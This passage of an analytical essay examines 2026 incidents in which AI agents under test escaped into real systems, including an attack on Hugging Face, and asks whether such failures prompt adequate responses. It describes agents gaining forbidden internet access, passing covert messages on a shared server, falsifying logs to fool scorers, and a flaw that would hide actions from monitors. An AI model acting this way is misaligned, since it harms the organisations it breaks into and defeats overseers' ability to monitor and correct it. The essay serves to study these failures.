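| AISI's tests | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September, to the government | 6–10 weeks |
| Anthropic's tests, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July to those affected, 30 July to the public | 3–4 months for the earliest |
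| Anthropic's tests, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September | 6–8 months |
| Gemini test | May 2026 | By September | Confirmed in September | Up to 5 months |

GTG-1002 is missing from the table because Anthropic does not say when the campaign began. The company published its findings about two months after detecting the hackers.

Most of the delay came before the companies discovered the incidents. OpenAI (2026) went public a day after linking its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so six days after finding its first three incidents. Earlier detection could therefore have saved months, compared with the days or weeks that earlier disclosure would have saved.

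Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its role after a separate alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own systems. While investigating that alert, its staff found login details that matched ones the attackers had taken from Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

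The victims of the Anthropic incidents did worse at detection, as neither of the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found it by reading the complete records it had kept of its own tests. An AI running on computers outside any developer's control would leave no such records, so investigators would have to rely on what its victims saw.

The delay was also longer than OpenAI's nine days, because there had been signs for two months. Agents began leaving each other messages on a shared server in May. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both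 to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

The agents then made a mistake that led to their discovery. On 4 July, they used the shared server so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline. The error had given OpenAI a chance to intervene, but the company fixed only the particular weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. By the following afternoon, about 20 hours after the first of the new runs that METR examined, agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

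So an error that people notice doesn't necessarily end the plan. Unless someone understands the error well enough to remove its cause, new copies of the same model can start again. In this case the new copies had an advantage, because OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use, and the company believes that this training had rewarded improvised communication of this kind.

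The agents also moved much faster than the people investigating them. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to having extensive control over several groups of the company's computers. OpenAI took about eight more days to learn that the agents were responsible. That delay is harmful but tolerable if people can reverse the intrusion. An AI attempting a takeover, however, might use those eight days to make itself much harder to stop.

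### Cases that nobody detected

These incidents are a biased sample because they include only cases that somebody discovered. If clumsy agents are easier to catch than competent ones, the known cases will make AI agents look clumsier than they are.

Let c be the true share of incidents that are clumsy, and let people detect a clumsy incident with chance d and a competent one with chance s. The clumsy share of the detected incidents is then

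cd / (cd + (1 − c)s).

Suppose half of all incidents are clumsy and half are competent, and people detect 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the competent ones. Out of 100 incidents, they would find 40 clumsy ones and five competent ones, so nearly 90% of the known incidents would be clumsy. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we can't correct for this bias.

The fourth Anthropic incident shows that cases can go undetected in practice, not only in theory. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that its July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a batch of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, which was reviewing the other three incidents. The fourth might still be unknown without that review.

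Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek (2026) reports only that there were no further cases of comparable or greater severity, so there may have been less severe ones. A search this large has to rely on AI, and its results depend on how well the AI recognises an incident.

METR's investigation gives some idea of how reliable such searches are. There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for its researchers to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR could not rule out that the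 model had misled it on purpose, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. People worry that AI systems monitoring other AI systems will make errors that help the systems they monitor, and this is a real example.

The agents at OpenAI also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined. All looked like small, obvious tests, but METR points out that better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. That is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the records METR was given.

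The known cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as when an agent tries to get into a real system, fails and moves on. If there are many such failures, agents are less capable than the known cases suggest. Searches of complete records can find both unnoticed failures and unnoticed successes. AISI's count of 19 actions includes failed attempts, but Anthropic's account of its July search covers only runs in which a model got into a real system, so it doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

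The number of runs searched doesn't give a useful rate either, because most of those runs may never have had a working internet connection, and a model without one could not have attacked anybody. The overall rate is six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs with a connection might be far higher. In AISI's tests, where every agent had internet access, about 8% of runs included an unauthorised action.

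### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Apart from GTG-1002, all the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have reported in detail happened in tests of hacking ability. The models had been instructed to attack something, and they lacked protections that the public versions have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the company's models had reduced safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Anthropic likewise says that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These are the companies' claims about their own products, but they are a good reason not to apply AISI's 8% to everyday use.

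The test conditions are less of an objection when the concern is AI takeover. Developers will keep testing their most capable models before adding every safeguard, because they need to know what the models can do. A misaligned model could therefore be the one under test. AISI concludes that unintended harm may come from agents in research settings as well as from people misusing public models. GTG-1002 also shows that serious intrusions can happen outside a test.

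The agents' aims are a bigger limitation. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. An agent trying to pass a test has no use for power over people once the test is over. Its false belief about a scorer also doesn't show how false beliefs would affect a takeover. If the agents at OpenAI had been trying to gain lasting control of Hugging Face, a shared misunderstanding of their situation would more likely have hurt their plan than motivated it.

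titotal could fairly point out that even these very capable agents misread their circumstances, crashed a server they depended on, and failed to persuade a maintainer. As far as anyone has reported, they gained no access that people could not take back. Critics could reply that agents full of such flaws nevertheless got into a series of real organisations, and that some of the flaws are what sent them there. The incidents support both observations, which apply to different outcomes. They are decent evidence that systems like these would fail at something as hard as a takeover, and stronger evidence that fallible systems can cause serious accidents. One of the investigators takes a darker view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

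These agents may also have been easier to detect than a hostile system would be. In the cases METR saw, when agents reasoned about falsifying their records, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, and they never mentioned fooling people. They also wrote out their intentions in reasoning that the researchers could later read. An AI attempting a takeover would have strong reason to hide from people, and OpenAI needed nine days to trace an attack by agents that made little effort to do so.

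## Whether failures lead people to act

titotal's argument requires people to find out which AI caused an attack, understand what the failure means, and do enough about it before a more capable system tries again.

### Why titotal expects a strong reaction

titotal thinks that people who study AI risk underestimate how strongly the public reacts to new and frightening threats. The attacks of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, and airline passengers were still taking off their shoes two decades later. Chernobyl killed fewer people than many expect, yet it helped hold back nuclear power for decades. In his view, a warning shot therefore doesn't have to be a global catastrophe.

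Failures other than takeover attempts could also lead people to act. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for soldiers, and a logistics AI that accidentally sends smallpox to a food laboratory. The company responsible would insist that its product had malfunctioned rather than rebelled, but he doubts that journalists or voters would care about the difference. He also expects people to misuse AI for smaller crimes first, since robbing Fort Knox is easier than conquering the world and appeals to more people.

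The first attacks by AI may be laughable, since an AI that misjudges its chances may be just as bad at attacking. People who watched it fail might decide that AI was no threat. titotal considers this a problem only if there are few hostile AIs. If there are many, he expects each attack to be slightly better than the last, and he can't see how people would miss the trend.

titotal illustrates this with a story. The first rogue chatbots are so bad at breaking into bank accounts that people dismiss them as a nuisance. Later, an AI assigned to build a car factory kills several people to hide a biology laboratory in the basement. Governments hold summits, and the companies promise that their newest designs won't rebel. The major powers ban nearly all AI development only after another AI releases a virus that kills several thousand people. So even in his own story, people need several disasters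 over several years before they respond adequately.

His historical examples are also mixed. The shoe rule was a response to a different attack, in December 2001, when a passenger tried and failed to set off a bomb in his shoes. This supports titotal's argument, because a failed attack with no deaths changed what travellers did for years. But the rule dealt with only one way of attacking an aircraft. After Chernobyl, the other reactors at the site went back into service, and the last one ran until 2000.

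Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from September 11 in *Will there be warning shots?*. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government were already prepared to propose one.

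### How a disaster can teach the wrong lesson

If people blame a disaster on the terrorist behind it, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, AI companies could use the disaster to argue for continuing AI development. After an attack with a biological weapon, they could say that the world urgently needs a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked an AI into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent system would have recognized the trick.

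The cause might also take a long time to emerge. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

A shock can also make people speed up. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the American public was frightened, although one American admiral dismissed it as a lump of iron that almost anyone could launch. Within two years the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Americans had already known about Soviet advances in rockets and bombs, but Sputnik made them take those advances seriously and race to compete. titotal accepts that this could happen with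 AI, for example if one country used it to topple a neighbour and other countries then wanted the same weapon.

People can also disagree about what a failed attack shows. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who compares early AI misbehaviour to a small child's threat to kill you, which most adults find funny. After a near miss, some people conclude that they were lucky and should be more careful, while others decide the danger was exaggerated because nothing bad happened. Some people cite the Cold War's many nuclear near misses as evidence that a nuclear war was never going to happen.

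This second reaction can be rational. Suppose, with invented figures, that people think their defences are equally likely to be strong, stopping 99% of attacks, or weak, stopping only half. After three failed attacks, they should be 89% confident that their defences are strong. This inference is sound if the fourth attacker is like the first three, but it is dangerous with AI because the next system will probably be more capable.

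### The Lemoine effect

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares named *The Lemoine Effect* after him. They believe that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and that others correctly dismiss it because the technology isn't yet that advanced. When the technology improves, they think, the issue is hard to raise again because everyone has learned not to take it seriously.

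For decades, science fiction treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a major event. When real chatbots began to make such claims, their developers mostly instructed them not to. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people got used to ignoring a sign that might matter later, though they don't think those chatbots were conscious. People may also have got used to AI systems deceiving researchers or trying to change their own code, because the first systems that did so were too weak to frighten anyone.

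Early alarms have the same statistical cause as titotal's premature attacks, because the most extreme member of a large group acts first. Although an early attack may help people, an early alarm may make them less willing to listen to the next one.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that the world had done nothing in response to such signs. The incidents of 2026 drew a much larger reaction, so the effect seems weaker than they feared. People who had ignored deception in laboratory tests paid attention when agents broke into real companies.

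### Eight conditions for a useful warning

Political scientists call a shock that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event." According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, such an event could matter for AI because governments find it hard to justify regulation against a danger that may never arrive, and a real incident lets them respond to something that has already gone wrong.

Not every incident will do this. In 2026, supporters of a halt to frontier AI development published a framework on LessWrong with eight criteria for a successful warning shot:

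1. Likely: the event is plausible enough that people can expect it to occur.
2. Timely: it occurs while people can still prevent the larger danger.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people experience it as a single moment and do not gradually get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it contradicts what its audience believed.
6. Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
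7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
8. Response availability: somebody has a workable policy ready, and influential people support it.

A pandemic that someone created with AI would probably meet the framework's criteria for a visceral, sudden and unexpected event, but do badly on attribution and backlash. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and they don't know where the 1918 influenza started. Showing that an AI had helped to design a virus would be harder still. An AI company might find the evidence in its records, but it might not have kept them, or might prefer to hide them. The attacker could also have spread the work over several accounts and models. Meanwhile, researchers would be using AI to fight the pandemic, which would give governments a reason to want more AI. The pandemic might also leave governments too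 busy to deal with AI.

A cyberattack on a power grid or water supply does better on attribution, since people will probably assume that an AI was involved. It can also make a strong impression. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline, which caused queues and panic buying. A more technically sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made much less impression outside the security world. According to the framework, an AI cyberattack probably wouldn't be unexpected, because people have heard warnings about one for years, and much of the reaction would probably go into buying AI for defence.

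They conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should act without waiting for one.

A checklist like this can make success look less likely than it is, just as dividing a takeover into more steps can make it look hopeless. Once an incident has happened, seven criteria remain. If it has an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it has only a 21% chance of meeting them all. But five such incidents, if independent of each other, would have a 69% chance of including at least one success. That chance would be lower if the incidents might all fail for a shared reason, for instance because every one of them made governments want better AI for defence. The history of research on dangerous pathogens suggests that some of the criteria may not be necessary.

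### Damage that came to look normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it did not work properly in the cold. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely. The engineers studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

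The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, NASA's managers followed the agency's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. Each decision seemed reasonable in light of earlier ones.

The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather. They had little evidence that cold was the problem, because O-rings had suffered damage on warm days too. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found a much clearer pattern by also counting the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or lower, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or higher.

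NASA had these figures before the launch. The commission knew what to look for because it knew which part had failed and how cold it had been. Before the accident, the O-rings were one of many known problems with the shuttle, and most of the others did not destroy it. So a warning can look obvious afterwards to people who would probably have missed it themselves.

NASA redesigned the joint, which never caused another disaster, but made no lasting change to how it treated warnings. Managers came to accept damage from pieces of insulating foam, which had fallen off and hit the shuttle on many flights without preventing its return. In January 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people.

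### Why understanding the cause isn't enough

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with the NASA of the 1960s. After the Apollo 1 fire, engineers traced the probable cause to a wire near a leaking coolant pipe. A door had worn away the wire's insulation. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The engineers could work this out because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI companies can't explain their models this way. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

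The Challenger disaster shows that people can understand a fault fairly well and still not act on it. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the shuttle's O-rings, but every damaged O-ring had come back from a successful mission. The Apollo 1 fire, by contrast, was obviously a failure. Most AI errors are more like the O-ring damage, because they come from systems that are otherwise doing useful work.

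The Hugging Face attack also only partly supports the claim that AI companies can't trace the causes of failures. METR traced the attack to a false belief about a scorer, and OpenAI found training that had probably encouraged the agents' messages. This is more than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted, but less than NASA knew about Apollo 1. The findings don't show how the model produces the behaviour, so OpenAI can't be sure that changing the training will remove it.

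### Learning from crashes

Civil aviation is the best example of people learning from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares credit detailed investigations by the US Federal Aviation Administration with helping to keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimate that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and instruments also made flying safer.

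Investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976, the United States introduced a confidential system, run by NASA, that lets anyone in aviation report a near miss. International rules also separate accident investigation from assigning blame, so people have less reason to hide what they know.

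Even this system can respond too slowly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the plane's software. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

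Learning from failures is easier in aviation than in AI. A model of airliner stays in service for decades, so the lessons of one crash remain useful for thousands of similar aircraft, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. A crash is also terrible but limited, so the industry has been able to learn from hundreds of them. Nobody could learn from a successful AI takeover, so lessons can come only from near misses and smaller accidents.

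### Research on dangerous pathogens

Before 2020, some biosecurity experts worried that a laboratory accident might start a pandemic, especially an accident in gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a leak should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers do and which have brought little benefit. In August 2025, such research was continuing largely without restriction around the world, and the issue had become more political.

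The United States responded in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, with a presidential order that stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. There was still almost no international coordination.

The US government had acted faster after much smaller accidents. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody died, but by October the government had paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, and it did not lift the pause until December 2017. Nobody disputed what had gone wrong in those laboratories, whereas the origin of COVID-19 became a political argument. A clear cause may therefore matter more than the number of deaths, at least when the response is cheap and affects few people.

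Pausing frontier AI development would be far more expensive. It would affect some of the world's most valuable companies, and many governments consider AI vital to their security. So the response in 2014 gives only limited reason to expect similar caution about AI.

### Hugging Face as a warning shot

The attack on Hugging Face meets some of the eight criteria much better than others:

| Criterion | How well the attack meets it |
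|---|---|
| Likely | Fully, since it happened |
| Timely | Probably well, since the agents gained no control that people could not take back |
| Visceral | Poorly, since there were no known injuries and most people noticed no disruption |
| Sudden | Well, since it lasted three days and became public within the same month |
| Unexpected | Partly, since experts had warned about rogue agents but the scale surprised even an investigator |
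| Attribution | Very well, since OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible |
| Backlash | Partly, since some politicians want limits on AI and others want to develop it faster |
| Response availability | Partly, since politicians soon had proposals but could not agree on one |

Attribution would be much weaker for a hostile AI that left no records with its developer.

The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack also look clearer now than they would have in June. Companies that run many agents receive many alerts, most of them harmless. Suppose one event in 10,000 is serious, and an alarm detects 90% of serious events but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones. It will produce about a hundred false alarms for every serious event it catches. Someone who ignores every alert will be right about 99% of the time, but after a disaster everyone will point to the alert that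 was real. This excuses OpenAI only partly, because the signs kept recurring until the agents crashed a server. By then, dismissing them was closer to NASA's treatment of the O-rings than to an understandable oversight.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded more strongly to later incidents than it had to those signs. In August, according to Axios, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

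The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and having teams of AI agents try to escape their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the publicly known incidents are only some of those it has found.

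On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

OpenAI did more than repair the fault that let the agents out in September. It also looked for flaws that no agent was yet known to have used, which resembles the best practice in aviation. But all of this work concerns keeping agents inside their environments. It doesn't show why they try to leave, or whether a more capable model would find a flaw that the testing agents missed. OpenAI went further when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it withheld a model over its behaviour instead of relying on stronger barriers.

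### What governments did

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, members of the House of Representatives presented the first bill. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. In September, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

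Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley also wants to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), this puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

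Not all of this was a direct reaction to the attack. Three other senators were negotiating a safety bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, according to LaCasse's unnamed sources in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The cyberattacks may have made politicians more willing to listen to the researcher. If so, the incidents and people's explanations of them together prompted the negotiations, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

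On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". In June, before the attack, he had ordered a voluntary system for government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the accord moved in the opposite direction, towards lighter regulation.

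Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to help keep the United States ahead in AI and to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. This resembles the reaction to Sputnik, when a shock made people want to win a race. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, responded more strictly by opening an investigation into several leading AI companies. It can punish misconduct under existing law, but that law was not written for AI takeovers.

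### The election and after

Voters were still interested in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. It also counts more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of their demand for electricity and water. Restrictions on data centres might slow AI development whatever voters' motives, but companies could build elsewhere, and the restrictions would not make any model safer.

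*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two developments that fit the danger better. House members from both parties formed a group that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction and to help find out why. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill, to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. These audits would cover a danger that has not yet caused a known disaster, which is unusual for legislation that follows a shock.

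By then, however, a scandal about the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent was drawing much of the attention. Lawmakers may restrict exports of AI chips to China before the new Congress meets in January. The restrictions could slow Chinese companies but would do little about an American model that escapes from a test.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December there was still no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain. Proposals ranged from safety standards and mandatory incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

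### Whether the response matches the danger

Most of the changes that have taken effect deal with agents breaking into computer systems. The accord also mentions biological and chemical threats, but the controls its signatories have promised are meant to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. These measures are useful because an AI attempting a takeover would probably need that access too. They would do less against a system that gained power through business or persuasion, or whose owners gave it the access it needed.

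Fixing individual faults can also be too slow. If agents have 20 equally likely ways to escape, closing five should reduce incidents by a quarter. But if newer agents try to escape twice as often, incidents will still rise by half overall. titotal's argument depends instead on the difficulty of takeover growing faster than the capabilities of AI systems.

Audits and incident reports are better suited to this because they can reveal faults nobody has thought of. Their value depends on whether anyone has the power to stop a company when an auditor finds something serious. Under the accord, the company's own board decides whether to stop. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

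According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. The auditors might not start work until almost six months after the attack on Hugging Face. If time horizons double every four months, AI agents will by then be able to complete tasks about 2.7 times as long as they could at the time of the attack.
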